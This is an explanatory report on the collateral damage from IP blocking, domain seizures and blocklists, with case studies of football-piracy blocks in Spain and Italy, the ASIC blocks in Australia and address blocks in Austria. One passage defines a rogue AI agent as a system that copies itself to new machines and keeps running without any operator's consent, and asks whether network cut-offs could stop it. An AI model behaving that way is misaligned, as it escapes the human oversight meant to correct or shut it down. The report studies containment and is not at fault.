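# Collateral damage from IP blocking, domain seizures and blocklists, and what it predicts about action against rogue AI agents

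## How addresses, names and routes are shared, and who can cut them off

Governments, courts, companies and volunteer groups usually cut off abusive parts of the internet by blocking addresses, taking over or suspending domain names, or publishing lists of addresses for others to refuse. Each of these is a network action, a step that makes an address, name or route unreachable in order to stop abuse. Many people and sites often share an address or name, so a network action can also cut off bystanders, meaning people, sites or services that were not the target.

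On the evening of Saturday, 7 November 2026, during matches in Spain's football league, the support forum of the internet provider Movistar went offline, as Elia reported in *Los bloqueos de LaLiga afectan al foro oficial de Movistar* (2026). A court order of December 2024 requires Spanish providers to block, during matches, the addresses that the league (LaLiga) links to pirate streams. The forum used two addresses of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites. All the operators, including Movistar itself, blocked both addresses, according to Van der Sar in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*. A pirate stream was probably using them too, but neither LaLiga nor Movistar has confirmed why they were on the list. By Sunday the forum had moved to an Amazon service. By late October, the blocks had already left Olivier Maras, a consultant in the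 town of Pego in Alicante, without access to his company for 115 hours, according to Bustos (2026) in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*.

### One web request, step by step

When a customer types the forum's name, comunidad.movistar.es, into a browser, the browser first needs the forum's IP address, because networks deliver traffic by number. In IPv4, the older and still dominant version of the system, the address is a 32-bit number written as four smaller numbers, such as 192.0.2.10.

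The domain name system (DNS), a directory spread over many servers, turns the name into the address. The browser queries a resolver, a server that the customer's internet provider usually runs, although anyone can switch to a public one. The resolver works through the name from right to left. The root servers refer it to the servers for .es, those refer it to the name servers for movistar.es, and these return the record for the full hostname. Sometimes the record holds another name. When Van der Sar looked up the forum after its move, the answer was movistar.lithium.com, a name under another company's domain, which led to Amazon. A fault or a seizure at either domain would have taken the forum down. Resolvers store answers for anywhere from minutes to a day or more, so DNS changes take effect gradually.

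Two kinds of company administer domain names. A registry operates a top-level domain such as .es or .com and keeps the master record of which name servers belong to each domain under it. A registrar sells names to the public and passes its customers' changes on to the registry.

Once the browser has the address, it sends packets to it across several independent networks. These networks use a protocol called BGP to announce to their neighbours which address ranges they can deliver to. Engineers write a range with a slash and the number of leading bits its addresses share, so an IPv4 range written /n holds 2^(32−n) addresses. A /24 holds 256 and a /16 holds 65,536. Most networks ignore announcements of anything smaller than a /24, so in practice 256 addresses is the smallest unit that a network can add to or withdraw from the internet as a whole. Inside its own network, an operator can discard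 the packets for a single address, which engineers call routing it into a black hole. Telefónica, Movistar's parent company, did this to the forum's address.

One server may hold thousands of sites, so the browser includes the hostname it wants in the message that opens an encrypted session. This field, the server name indication (SNI), lets the server choose the right site and present its certificate, a file that proves to the browser that it has reached the genuine site. What follows is encrypted, but in the ordinary form of the protocol the hostname is not. An internet provider with suitable equipment can therefore read the hostname and break off connections to it without blocking other sites at the same address.

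Blocking by hostname is more precise than blocking by address, but the provider must inspect the contents of packets, while an address block needs only a line in a router. Hostname blocking is also becoming less dependable. Some browsers and large web services support an extension called Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the hostname from everyone between the browser and the server. The provider then sees a connection to a shared address and cannot tell which site the customer wants, which makes it harder to block only that site and more tempting to block the whole address.

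What a visitor sees during a block depends on the provider. Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad*, a first-hand account by a developer living in Spain, describes a notice on the provider Digi that cites the court ruling and links to a LaLiga press release. On Movistar, the connection just hangs. To show a notice on an encrypted page, the provider has to answer in the site's place without having the site's certificate. In *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, reports finding a substitute certificate on Digi's network. OONI classes this as an interception attack. Letting the connection hang requires no substitute certificate, but visitors then tend to look for the fault in their own equipment and may never learn that someone has blocked the site.

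### Why one address serves so many

IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, fewer than the devices now online. As addresses grew scarce and expensive, operators put more users and more sites behind each one. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, traces this history and distinguishes an address's role as a locator, which shows where to deliver packets, from its role as an identifier, which shows who is at the other end. An address once did both. A shared address still works as a locator but largely fails as an identifier, though many blocking policies still treat it as one.

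Users share addresses through network address translation (NAT). Devices in a home or office have private addresses that work only inside the local network, and the router replaces them with one public address as packets leave. To direct replies to the right device, the router gives each connection its own port number, a 16-bit label in the packet. Internet providers use the same technique, called carrier NAT, to put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public address. An address has 65,536 ports, so a provider that reserves 256 for each customer can fit about 250 customers on it, and more if it assigns ports only as connections open. A website that blocks a shared address because of one abusive customer also blocks everyone else using it.

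On the server side, address sharing began with ordinary web hosting. A hosting company puts many customers' sites on one machine with one address, and the machine uses the hostname in each request to pick the site. Encrypted sites usually needed their own addresses until SNI let browsers send the hostname before the server presented its certificate.

Content delivery networks (CDNs) took sharing much further. A CDN such as Cloudflare keeps copies of its customers' pages in many cities, answers visitors from the nearest one and absorbs floods of hostile traffic before they reach the customer's server. It can announce the same address range from all those cities at once, so a single address leads to different machines in Madrid and Tokyo. Customers do not normally choose their addresses. *Why your site is blocked in Spain during football matches*, an explanation the web host Magic Pages wrote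 for its clients, notes that the addresses come from a shared pool and that switching to different ones would not help for long, since the pirate streams move too.

IPv6, the successor to IPv4, has 128-bit addresses, so there is no shortage of them. It does not end address sharing, because much of the internet still depends on IPv4 and because a small pool of shared addresses is easier for a CDN to run, even when more are available.

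A CDN also hides the address of the server behind it, which is LaLiga's main complaint against Cloudflare. According to Xataka On's *Spanish soccer league ordered ISPs to block access to Cloudflare*, Cloudflare answers that it cannot remove content it does not host. That is true, although a CDN can stop serving a customer. The pirate's server then stays online with its own host and can reappear through another CDN or under its own address.

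In *El edificio de la Calle Nube, 104*, Casares (2026) compares a Cloudflare address to a huge apartment building with one street number. A resident steals electricity, and the power company (LaLiga) persuades a judge to stop all deliveries to the building every weekend. The postmen are the internet providers, and Cloudflare is the building's manager. The comparison is fair except that a letter has the flat number on the envelope, while a packet has only the IP address on the outside. The site's name is in the SNI field of the first message, so a provider must inspect the message to find it, and it may be encrypted.

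### Where someone can cut the connection

Somebody can stop the request at each stage. The table lists these points roughly from narrowest to widest, with blocklists last because their entries can vary in size.

| Cut-off point | Who can act | Whom it stops | Who else shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting account | The hosting company; for a site behind a CDN, the CDN can also end its service | Everyone trying to reach that customer's site or machine | Usually nobody, unless the customer runs a platform or resells space |
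| Hostname | The operator of the domain's name servers; a resolver operator; an internet provider that reads SNI | All visitors, or only the users of that resolver or provider | Every page and account under the same hostname |
| Domain | The registrar or the registry, by its own policy or on a court's order | Visitors everywhere, once resolvers drop their stored answers | Every hostname under the domain, and all email that uses it |
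| Single address | The host or CDN that holds it; an internet provider; any site's firewall | Everyone, the provider's customers, or the users who connect from that address | Other sites on the server or CDN; other customers behind a carrier NAT |
| Address range | The same parties | The same groups, for every address in the range | All customers of the host, cloud company or provider that uses the range |
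| Route | The network that announces the range; transit networks, which carry other networks' traffic for a fee | Everyone whose traffic depends on that route | At least 256 addresses in a public BGP announcement, often many thousands |
| Blocklist | The list operator adds the entry; mail servers, firewalls and networks apply it | Whoever sends from or runs a service at the listed address or domain, wherever a subscriber applies the list | Fellow users of the entry, and later holders of the same address |

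Action close to the source takes effect worldwide, while an internet provider's block affects only its own customers. Much of the appeal of blocking is that the provider can act without help from the target's host. In a 2023 discussion paper summarised by OONI, the European Union Intellectual Property Office noted that blocking IP addresses may be the only practical option when a host will not cooperate, or when a pirate service supplies an app and uses no domain name. It also warned that operators can move quickly to new addresses and that users can get round a block with a virtual private network.

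The single-address row covers two situations. An internet provider can block a CDN's address as a destination, which makes every site behind it unreachable for the provider's customers and mainly harms the site owners and their visitors. A website's firewall can also refuse an address as a source because of an abusive user, which cuts off everyone else who shares that address from that one site. These bystanders may have nothing in common with the abusive user except an internet provider.

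A registry can take a domain offline by setting a status called serverHold, which removes the name from the DNS so that lookups fail. Registrars have an equivalent. In a domain seizure, someone else takes control of the name, usually by court order, and can point it at a notice or another machine. That machine may be a sinkhole, a server that receives traffic meant for malicious machines after someone has redirected their names or addresses. Sinkholes help investigators identify the computers in an infected network, because those computers keep connecting to it for instructions. If ordinary users also rely on the name, their traffic reaches the sinkhole too, and the operator has to forward it correctly or cut them off.

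Blocklists divide responsibility between the list's operator, who only publishes an opinion about an address, and the subscribers, who refuse traffic from it, generally automatically and without checking the listing. A person whose mail bounces may have to persuade the list operator, the mail server's owner or the company that holds the address, and it is often unclear whom to approach first.

### Collateral damage and overblocking

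Collateral damage is the harm a network action causes to bystanders. Overblocking means blocking more sites or users than the order or policy targeted. The two can occur together, but either can also occur with little or none of the other. For example, blocking an address that hosts a thousand abandoned sites overblocks heavily but harms almost nobody. Suspending a single domain exactly as a judge ordered may involve no overblocking, yet everyone with an email account on that domain loses access to it.

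People also disagree about what a blocking order aims at. Van der Sar recalls that LaLiga told the news site TorrentFreak in 2025 that its system was "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services". Yet LALIGA's *Official statement* (2025), published that February, had linked disruptions at multiple Spanish websites to blocks it had requested, though it blamed Cloudflare for the disruptions. If the aim is to block a list of addresses, a provider that blocks every address on it has been precise, but if the aim is to stop pirate streams, every other site on those addresses counts as overblocking. The European Information Society Institute, which Cloudflare quotes, used a third standard for Russia and counted a site as collateral if the block on it lacked legal justification. Purpose is the most useful standard for anyone who has to order a block, because the list itself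 may be wrong.

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts and keeps itself running without the control or consent of any responsible operator. It would need the network to reach the machines it runs on, copy itself to new ones and use other services, and no operator would be there to obey a shutdown order. The question is therefore whether hosts, registries and internet providers could stop it by cutting off its network access, and how many bystanders would lose access too.

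## Estimating who else a block will cut off

Anyone planning to block a website's IP address can find out beforehand which other sites the block will probably cut off. They can collect domain names, look up their addresses, work out which domains would lose all their addresses and which only some, and weight the result by who uses each site and for what. OONI did this after blocking in Spain and found that more than half a million domains had been blocked at some point during matches, but the same lookups work just as well in advance. Van der Sar reports in *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking* that LaLiga has questioned OONI's methodology and that Cloudflare partly sponsored the research.

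### Finding the other sites

The DNS has no index of all the names that lead to a given IP address, so anyone estimating a block's effects has to look up every domain on a long list and group the results by address. The estimate leaves out any domain that isn't on the list.

For .com and other generic top-level domains, the best source is the zone file, the registry's own list of the domains under it. Researchers can request these files through a service of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, but *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) notes that some registries do not take part and some requests fail. Ready-made collections are also incomplete. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) reports that OpenINTEL, a project that looks up a large part of the DNS every day, covered roughly 65% of second-level domains (names like example.com).

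Country domains are harder to list, which matters because a national block mostly hurts sites with a national audience. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) compared domain lists drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with the number of domains registered in five European countries. The lists covered 13.4% of German domains and 23.7% of Slovak ones. The Polish list reached 31.0%, but only after the researchers added nine older crawls and followed links. Of the five registries, only Slovakia's publishes its full list. A court or ministry may be able to get its own registry's list even if a researcher cannot.

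Zone files also leave out the hostnames under each domain, so a blogging platform with a million blogs counts once. OONI caught more of these hostnames by adding names from Certificate Transparency logs, the public records of certificates issued to websites. None of these sources include services that an app contacts by IP address without using a name.

Large services return different addresses depending on where and when a lookup runs, as *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) explains. A query from Brussels may therefore not show which address a customer in Valencia would use. OONI queried its 9.2 million domains four times a day from inside Spain and from a comparison point abroad. A planner should do the same from the networks that will apply the block, and repeat it shortly before the block starts, because CDNs move their customers between addresses.

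The next step is to compare each domain's addresses with the list of addresses to be blocked. OONI called a domain "fully blocked" if all its addresses were on the blocked list and "partially blocked" if only some were. Browsers usually try another address when one fails, so visitors to a partially blocked site may notice only a delay. OONI had no measurements for some addresses and assumed they were open. A planner knows exactly which addresses are on the new order, but should also include every block already in force, because a site with two addresses may have already lost one to an earlier block.

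This sorting still misses sites that break indirectly. A page whose own address isn't blocked may load its payment form, login or scripts from one that is. The blocked names in Spain included Amazon storage servers and the Terraform registry, from which programmers' tools download components. A failure there can stop work at companies whose websites appear to work normally. Loading the most-used sites in an automated browser with the planned block switched on can reveal such failures.

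### From domains to people

A count of domains can be badly misleading because it includes sites that nobody uses. Habib and colleagues found a single Google address that hosted more than 43 million parked domains, which are domains that someone has registered but is not using. It hosted them from 2020 until October 2023, when they moved to an Amazon address.

A more useful estimate adds up the expected harm for each domain d:

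D = Σ u_d × v_d × s_d

Here u_d is the number of people subject to the block who would otherwise use the site during it, v_d is the harm to each of them from losing the site, and s_d is the share of access lost, which is 1 for a full block and lower for a partial one.

Popularity rankings give a first estimate of u_d. Habib and colleagues cite earlier research that the top million websites receive about 95% of user traffic, so checking those covers most everyday browsing. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) uses the number of DNS queries for a name to estimate how much damage malicious domains do. The same count could be used for innocent domains, although it misses many repeat visits because resolvers store answers. Both measures are of little use for small local sites. The company in Pego that the football blocks cut off, for example, would hardly appear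 in a world ranking.

There is no dataset for v_d, so someone has to read the list of affected domains. The domains that OONI found blocked included a court in Bergamo and Australia's national register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling. Few people in Spain need either site on a Saturday evening, but those who do may need it badly, so numbers are not much help in such cases. It is probably better to search the list for courts, hospitals, public services, payment systems and software suppliers, and to treat a match as a reason to stop and look for another method.

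### How many sites share an address

Habib and colleagues give the best recent figures on how often domains share IP addresses. Using OpenINTEL's records for February 2025, they found that fewer than 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had an IPv4 address to themselves. In April 2025, the share was 9% among the million most popular domains, and only 19% even among the top 100. Fifty addresses served 55% of all domains in the three zones, or 48% when addresses that hosted only parked domains were left out. Sharing has also grown. In 2015, 80% of the domains were on 0.9% of the addresses, and by 2024 they were on 0.2%.

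IP blocking has disrupted Cloudflare's business, and one of the four researchers, Marwan Fayed, works there. Sudheesh Singanamalla used to work there, and Zakir Durumeric also works for Censys, a security company that collects data on internet services. They disclose this in the paper. The ties to Cloudflare matter more for the figures on users, which come from Cloudflare's traffic logs, than for the figures on websites, which come from DNS records that other researchers can collect.

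Averages are of little use for estimating the damage from a particular block, because hosting companies differ so much. Squarespace's busiest address served over 9 million domains, but its median address served three. Wix's busiest served over 5 million, and its median address served four. Amazon, Cloudflare and Google Cloud consistently had thousands of domains on each of their busiest addresses. The European Union Intellectual Property Office advises excluding ranges known to be used for shared hosting, which would have kept the busiest of these addresses off any blocklist. Applied strictly, though, the advice would rule out blocking most IP addresses that host websites, since only 16% of those in the study hosted a single domain.

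An older study, *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2020), seems to contradict all this. It compared five public blocklists from July 2019 with three collections of DNS data. Almost half of the listed addresses it could match hosted just one domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. The study concluded that blocking by address did much less collateral damage than people had thought.

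Most of the conflict arises because Hoang and colleagues counted addresses, while the 0.2% figure is a share of domains. If nine of ten addresses host one site each and the tenth hosts 991, then 90% of the addresses host a single site, but only 9 of the 1,000 sites, or 0.9%, have an address to themselves. Blocking a randomly chosen address will therefore probably cut off no other site, but blocking the address of a randomly chosen site will almost certainly cut off 990 others. Similarly, in the 2019 data, 70.5% of the IPv4 addresses hosted one domain, but only 17.5% of the domains had an address to themselves.

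The figure that applies depends on how the target was found. A list of machines caught guessing passwords is a sample of addresses, many of which host no website. The strictest of the five lists contained about 625 million addresses, of which between 3,587 and 145,540 appeared in the DNS collections, so the finding doesn't cover the rest or the people who connect from them. A complaint about a pirate or phishing site starts from a domain, so the odds reported by Habib and colleagues apply.

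The reassuring conclusion has other weaknesses. Listed addresses were less likely to host a single domain than addresses in general, so shared addresses were not underrepresented on the lists. Hoang and colleagues tested 1,257 politically or socially sensitive websites and found little collateral damage from blocking their addresses, but they appear to have counted only other sensitive sites at each address, which leaves out ordinary sites that would also be blocked.

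Abuse has also moved towards large, reputable hosting providers since 2019. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* found 587,784 malicious domains on Cloudflare's network, more than on any other, and 218,808 on Amazon's main network, which ranked third. The study attributes this to attackers' preference for reputable providers, which defenders are less willing to block. Size also explains part of it, since about a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare. A planner should expect a malicious website to share its IP address with many other sites until a lookup shows otherwise.

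### When one wide filter beats several narrow ones

Network operators sometimes need to refuse traffic from many hostile addresses at once. Routers keep their filters in fast, expensive memory with limited room, so an operator may have to block whole ranges, including the innocent addresses in them. *Optimal Filtering of Malicious IP Sources* (Soldo, Markopoulou and Argyraki, 2008) treats the choice of which ranges to block as a mathematical problem.

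Each address gets a weight: zero or more if it is good, zero or less if it is bad. For a range r, let g_r be the total weight of its good addresses and b_r the total weight of its bad ones with the minus sign removed. Let x_r be 1 if the operator blocks the range and 0 if not. With at most F filters, and without covering any bad address twice, the operator should

minimise Σ (g_r − b_r) × x_r, subject to Σ x_r ≤ F.

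A negative total means the filters do more good than harm. Soldo and colleagues describe the negative terms as a penalty for malicious traffic left unblocked, but in the formula they are a credit for malicious traffic that is blocked. The choice of filters is the same either way, because if B is the total weight of all bad addresses, collateral damage plus unblocked abuse equals Σ g_r x_r + (B − Σ b_r x_r), which is the formula above plus the constant B.

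In an invented example, the range 192.0.2.0/24 contains five bad addresses, ending in .17, .18, .20, .22 and .200. It also contains forty good addresses in use, two of which (.19 and .21) are among the first four bad ones. The rest of the range is empty. The operator is willing to cut off three good addresses to stop one bad one, so each good address has a weight of 1 and each bad one a weight of −3. The smallest range that holds the first four bad addresses is 192.0.2.16/29, which runs from .16 to .23.

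| Filters | Number used | Bad addresses blocked | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad address | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Three bad addresses, one by one | 3 | 3 | 0 | −9 |
| The /29 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 − 12 = −10 |
| The /29 and .200 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 − 15 = −13 |
| All five bad addresses, one by one | 5 | 5 | 0 | −15 |
| The whole /24 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 40 − 15 = +25 |

With five filters available, the operator should block each bad address separately, which harms nobody. With fewer, blocking the /29 is the better choice. It is better even than three separate filters, because it catches a fourth bad address, which counts for 3, while the two bystanders count against it by only 2. If a bad address counted for only 1, the /29 would score −2, and three separate filters would have a lower, and therefore better, score of −3.

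Blocking the whole /24 is worse than doing nothing. Compared with the /29, it catches one more bad address but raises the number of bystanders cut off from 2 to 40, so it is better only if stopping .200 is worth more than keeping 38 good addresses connected. An operator with a single filter and orders to stop every bad address would still have to use the /24, because no smaller range contains both .17 and .200. Soldo and colleagues treat blocking every bad address and blocking only some of them as separate problems, BLOCK-ALL and BLOCK-SOME.

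For real lists, the algorithm arranges the bad addresses in a tree in which each branching point is the smallest address range containing all the bad addresses below it. It works up from the single addresses, and at each branching point it finds the best way to divide each possible number of filters between the two branches. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of bad addresses.

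They tested the method on 61 days of attack reports from DShield, a service that collects firewall logs, together with simulated legitimate traffic. On one list, the method caused up to 85% less collateral damage than a standard clustering method. On the list whose bad addresses were most scattered, leaving 10% of them unblocked reduced collateral damage by 60%. These results assume favourable conditions. The algorithm starts with a correct list of bad addresses and data on where legitimate traffic comes from, and an operator in the middle of an attack may have neither.

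A planner can use the same arithmetic to rank blocks on websites, with D supplying the weights of the good addresses. But the arithmetic adds up harm one address at a time, which doesn't work for a site with two addresses, where blocking one may do little but blocking both takes the site offline. The planner therefore needs to check again for fully blocked domains after choosing the whole set of filters.

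### Collateral damage by type of network

The trade-off in blocking a whole network depends heavily on the kind of network. In *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026) studied a pool of volunteer-run proxies that help people get round censorship. They ranked networks by the number of proxies seen in each, then calculated how many proxies and popular domains a censor would block by working down the ranking.

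Blocking more networks causes little extra collateral damage at first, but the damage jumps further down the ranking. Blocking the top 1% of networks would stop about 30% of the observed proxies and cut off 2.45% of the million most popular domains. Blocking the top 5% would stop over 50% of the proxies and cut off about 3.5% of the domains, but none of the 100 most popular. Further down, adding one Amazon network raised the share of the top 100 domains lost from 1.37% to 5.48%, and adding Cloudflare raised it from 8.22% to 17.81%. Hosting networks held under 15% of the proxies but accounted for over 80% of the collateral damage to domains, while internet providers' networks held over 80% of the proxies and accounted for less than 10% of the damage.

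The figure for internet providers is low partly because the measure counts domains. Homes host few popular websites, so blocking a residential network causes almost no collateral damage by this measure, even if it prevents millions of people from using a service or reaching each other directly. Chen and colleagues mention disruption to peer-to-peer services as one such harm and leave it to future work.

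To estimate that harm, the planner needs to know how many people use each address, and no public record shows this. Habib and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in a 0.1% sample of requests to Cloudflare on 26 February 2025, after removing traffic identified as automated. The sample contained about 196 million client addresses, and 5% of them sent 55% of the requests. At least two browser or app versions appeared behind 44% of the addresses, and more than 7,000 appeared behind a single address. Neither the number of requests nor the number of versions shows how many people use an address, since one person may use several browsers and thousands of people may use the same one.

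The concentration also varies between countries in ways that are hard to predict. In Zimbabwe, 5% of addresses sent 83% of the requests. Habib and colleagues tested whether dominant internet providers, mobile networks or a historical shortage of addresses explained these differences, and none did. A planner cannot safely use the country or connection type to infer how many people share a client address. Before blocking an address, a website can at least check its logs for how many accounts have recently signed in from it.

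## Blocking an address that many websites share

In 2013 staff at Australia's financial regulator ordered blocks on IP addresses without knowing that many websites can share one, and they stopped soon after finding out. Austrian internet providers made a similar mistake in 2022 and undid it in about two days. Italy and Spain run ongoing schemes to block pirated football streams, and these have repeatedly blocked unrelated websites too, since 2024 in Italy and since 2025 in Spain. The organisations behind these schemes have known about the problem for most of that time, so ignorance cannot explain why it continues.

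### Australia, 2013

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, was trying to stop gangs that phoned people and talked them into worthless investments. Between September 2009 and April 2013 it investigated at least 17 such cases, in which Australians lost more than A$8 million. The gangs ran their websites from foreign hosts. According to ASIC's submission to a parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into subsection 313(3) of the Telecommunications Act 1997* (2014), some of these hosts ignored requests to remove a site. When a host complied, the gang moved to another and lost very little time online.

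From June 2012 ASIC tried blocking instead, using section 313(3) of the Telecommunications Act, which lets government agencies require reasonable help from telecoms companies in enforcing the law. A senior manager at ASIC signed each blocking notice, without needing approval from a judge or minister. ASIC sent the notices to the carriers that controlled Australia's international links, including Telstra and Optus, so it could reach most Australian users without contacting every internet provider.

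On about 3 April 2013 ASIC learned that a repeat offender had opened another fraudulent site, and it asked several carriers to block the site's IP address for two months. On the evening of 11 April one of the carriers told ASIC that the block had also cut off the website of the Melbourne Free University. ASIC then asked the carriers to lift the block. About 1,090 websites turned out to share the address, and many Australians had been unable to reach them for eight days.

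When ASIC reviewed its earlier requests, it found a much bigger block from March, of an address that hosted 253,156 websites, according to the Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2013). More than 99.6% of them appeared to have no content, which leaves about 1,000 at most. iTnews' *ASIC blocked 250,000 websites in March* also reports fewer than 1,000 active sites and adds that none had an Australian (.au) name. ASIC had requested the block for one month, and it had probably been in force for more than two weeks before the review found it. Later accounts sometimes merge the two incidents. For example, iTnews' *Labor, Coalition unite on controversial website blocking powers* describes 250,000 sites hit in an attempt to block 1,200, but those 1,200 were the sites affected by the April block, and nearly all of them were bystanders too.

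The bigger block does not seem to have achieved much. ASIC's list of requests includes the same fraud, Global Capital Wealth, in both March and April, so the gang had apparently moved from one shared address to another within about two weeks.

ASIC told the Senate that it had received one complaint and knew of no financial losses. This is weak evidence that the blocks did little harm, because carriers showed no notice in place of the blocked sites. A site owner abroad would have had to notice a drop in Australian visitors and guess the reason. The Melbourne Free University was local, which probably helped someone trace the fault.

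ASIC's internal review found that the overblocking happened because the teams requesting blocks did not know that one IP address could host several websites. They also believed that carriers needed an IP address rather than a domain name. The review required them to consult ASIC's own forensic specialists and to work out with the carriers how to block only the target. But ASIC made no further section 313 blocking requests, at least up to its submission in August 2014. Instead, it went back to asking hosts and registries to suspend fraudulent sites voluntarily.

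A House of Representatives committee reported on the affair in 2015. According to iTnews, it criticised the poor targeting and the time ASIC took to notice. It recommended that agencies have or borrow technical experts and adopt common guidelines, including approval by senior staff and a page telling visitors who had blocked a site, why, and how to ask for a review. The Australian Government (2015) accepted both recommendations. The committee refused to restrict blocking to serious crime, as the Department of Communications had suggested, or to limit which agencies could use it. ASIC had argued against sending requests through a central agency because investors can lose money for as long as a fraudulent site stays up. That is a fair objection to a slow review, but looking up an address takes minutes, and ASIC's blocks lasted weeks or months.

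The remedy seems to have worked, though its coverage is limited. iTnews' *ASIC and ACCC had 5579 websites blocked in three weeks*, based on a freedom of information request, found no repeat of ASIC's 2013 mistake. But the blocking requests it examined were informal. Agencies must report section 313 blocks to the communications regulator, and these requests may have been left out of the reports because they didn't use section 313.

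### Austria, 2022

At the end of August 2022, several Austrian internet providers blocked 11 Cloudflare addresses to stop 14 websites that copyright holders had complained about. Thousands of other sites became unreachable in Austria for about two days, according to Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022). Lüthje writes in *Network shutdown* that people noticed on a Sunday evening, when an online shop and other sites would not open from Austria. Nobody had told Cloudflare about the block in advance. It first heard of the problem from customers, whose complaints looked like reports of a partial internet outage, and learned the cause from the press.

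Sources disagree about who put the addresses on the list. Cloudflare says that a court ordered the block. TorrentFreak's *IP Address Blocking Banned After Anti-Piracy Court Order Hit Cloudflare* (2023) likewise describes new orders that listed IP addresses alongside the domain names and that the providers had no chance to contest. But *Net Neutrality Report 2023* (2023), from the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR, says that a spokesperson for the rights holder denied including these addresses in the formal warning to the providers, who then promptly removed the blocks. If the spokesperson was right, nobody had asked for the addresses to be blocked. That would explain why the blocks were so easy to undo, since a provider took no legal risk by unblocking addresses that the rights holder had disowned.

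The regulator's decision-making body, the Telekom-Control-Kommission (TKK), ruled on 7 August 2023 that a related address block had broken the European Union's net neutrality regulation. The address belonged to DDoS-Guard, another CDN. The block targeted a copy of the streaming portal s.to, which could be opened directly at that address, although its domain name led to a different one. A DNS block alone would therefore have left the site reachable. The rights holder, which TorrentFreak names as SATEL Film, considered it more effective to combine the two blocks.

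The TKK commissioned an expert opinion and considered another from the rights holder. According to RTR's *Net Neutrality Report 2024* (2024), the TKK concluded that the address also hosted other content, which no outsider could list completely. The pirated films came from other addresses and were only embedded in the site's pages. The site's operator and visitors could easily evade the IP block, and the owners of other sites at the address could not easily find out that some providers had blocked them. The TKK prohibited the IP block as disproportionate but found no violation in the DNS blocks.

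Some of this reasoning also applies to DNS blocks, which are at least as easy to evade. Even a partial list of the sites sharing an address can reveal one important enough to rule out a block, so the impossibility of a complete list is less decisive than it seems. A stronger reason for the decision is that a DNS block could achieve most of the same effect without cutting off unrelated domains. That reason holds even without an exact count of those domains.

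The regulation the TKK applied is also in force in Italy and Spain. It allows internet providers to block when the law or a court requires it, but the TKK read it as still requiring the block to be proportionate in the particular case. Austria had an authority willing to examine whether the block was proportionate after the providers had complied.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

An ongoing blocking scheme keeps adding addresses, so the number of untargeted websites it blocks can keep growing unless somebody removes old entries. In Russia, an extreme example, address blocks had made over 6.5 million internet resources unreachable by 28 June 2017. Cloudflare cites the European Information Society Institute's estimate that 97% of them were collateral damage.

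Italy's scheme is a platform called Piracy Shield, which the communications regulator AGCOM has run since February 2024 under a law of July 2023. Rights holders enter the domain names and IP addresses of pirate streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. The deadline is short because a football match loses most of its commercial value when it ends, so an order the next day would come too late. Thirty minutes is too short for a judge to consider each entry, but a computer can compare each one with a list of important services and shared addresses in seconds.

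The platform's record suggests that such checks have been missing or inadequate. In 2024 it blocked Google Drive, according to L'Indipendente's *Nella sua lotta alla pirateria, AGCOM multa Cloudflare per 14 milioni* (2026). Checking entries against a list of the few hundred most-used services would have caught that one. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) reports on a study that found 510 legitimate sites blocked for an average of 320 days. A match lasts about two hours, so for nearly all of that time the blocks protected no live broadcast. During a block that long, a pirate may also abandon the address and somebody else may receive it, and the block then harms only bystanders.

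AGCOM's commissioners disagree about the scheme. Massimiliano Capitanio defends its measures as "targeted and proportionate" in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Cloudflare prove it wants to block piracy*, and denies that the regulator hits services and users indiscriminately. By November 2024, Elisa Giomi had proposed suspending the platform, and she later opposed the fine on Cloudflare, according to L'Indipendente. In June 2026, an AGCOM commissioner publicly disputed the official figures on the scheme's performance, according to Vitale.

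The scheme has spread beyond internet providers, whose blocks users can get round. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare faces €14.2 million fine from Italian regulator over piracy enforcement*, AGCOM formally called on VPN companies, search engines and public resolvers, such as Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, to take part on 23 October 2024. By then AGCOM had written to Cloudflare twice. It told the company that a substantial share of the sites it had acted against over the previous decade used Cloudflare's services, and invited it to register with the platform and receive the blocking notices directly. Cloudflare did not reply or attend the technical meetings, but it encouraged its customers to complain about the blocks.

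AGCOM's *Delibera n. 49/25/CONS* (2025), adopted on 18 February, then ordered Cloudflare to block access to the listed content. According to Advanced Television's *Italy*, Cloudflare could either stop resolving the domain names and stop routing traffic to the IP addresses, or use another method with the same effect. Cloudflare did not comply, and AGCOM fined it about 14 million euros, or 1% of its worldwide turnover. By then, Piracy Shield had disabled more than 65,000 hostnames.

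Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, responded to the fine by saying the company was considering ending its free security services for users in Italy, withdrawing its donated protection for the Milan–Cortina Winter Olympics and removing its servers from Italian cities, as quoted in TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*. Ending the free services would harm users who, like the owners of the blocked sites, had no part in the dispute.

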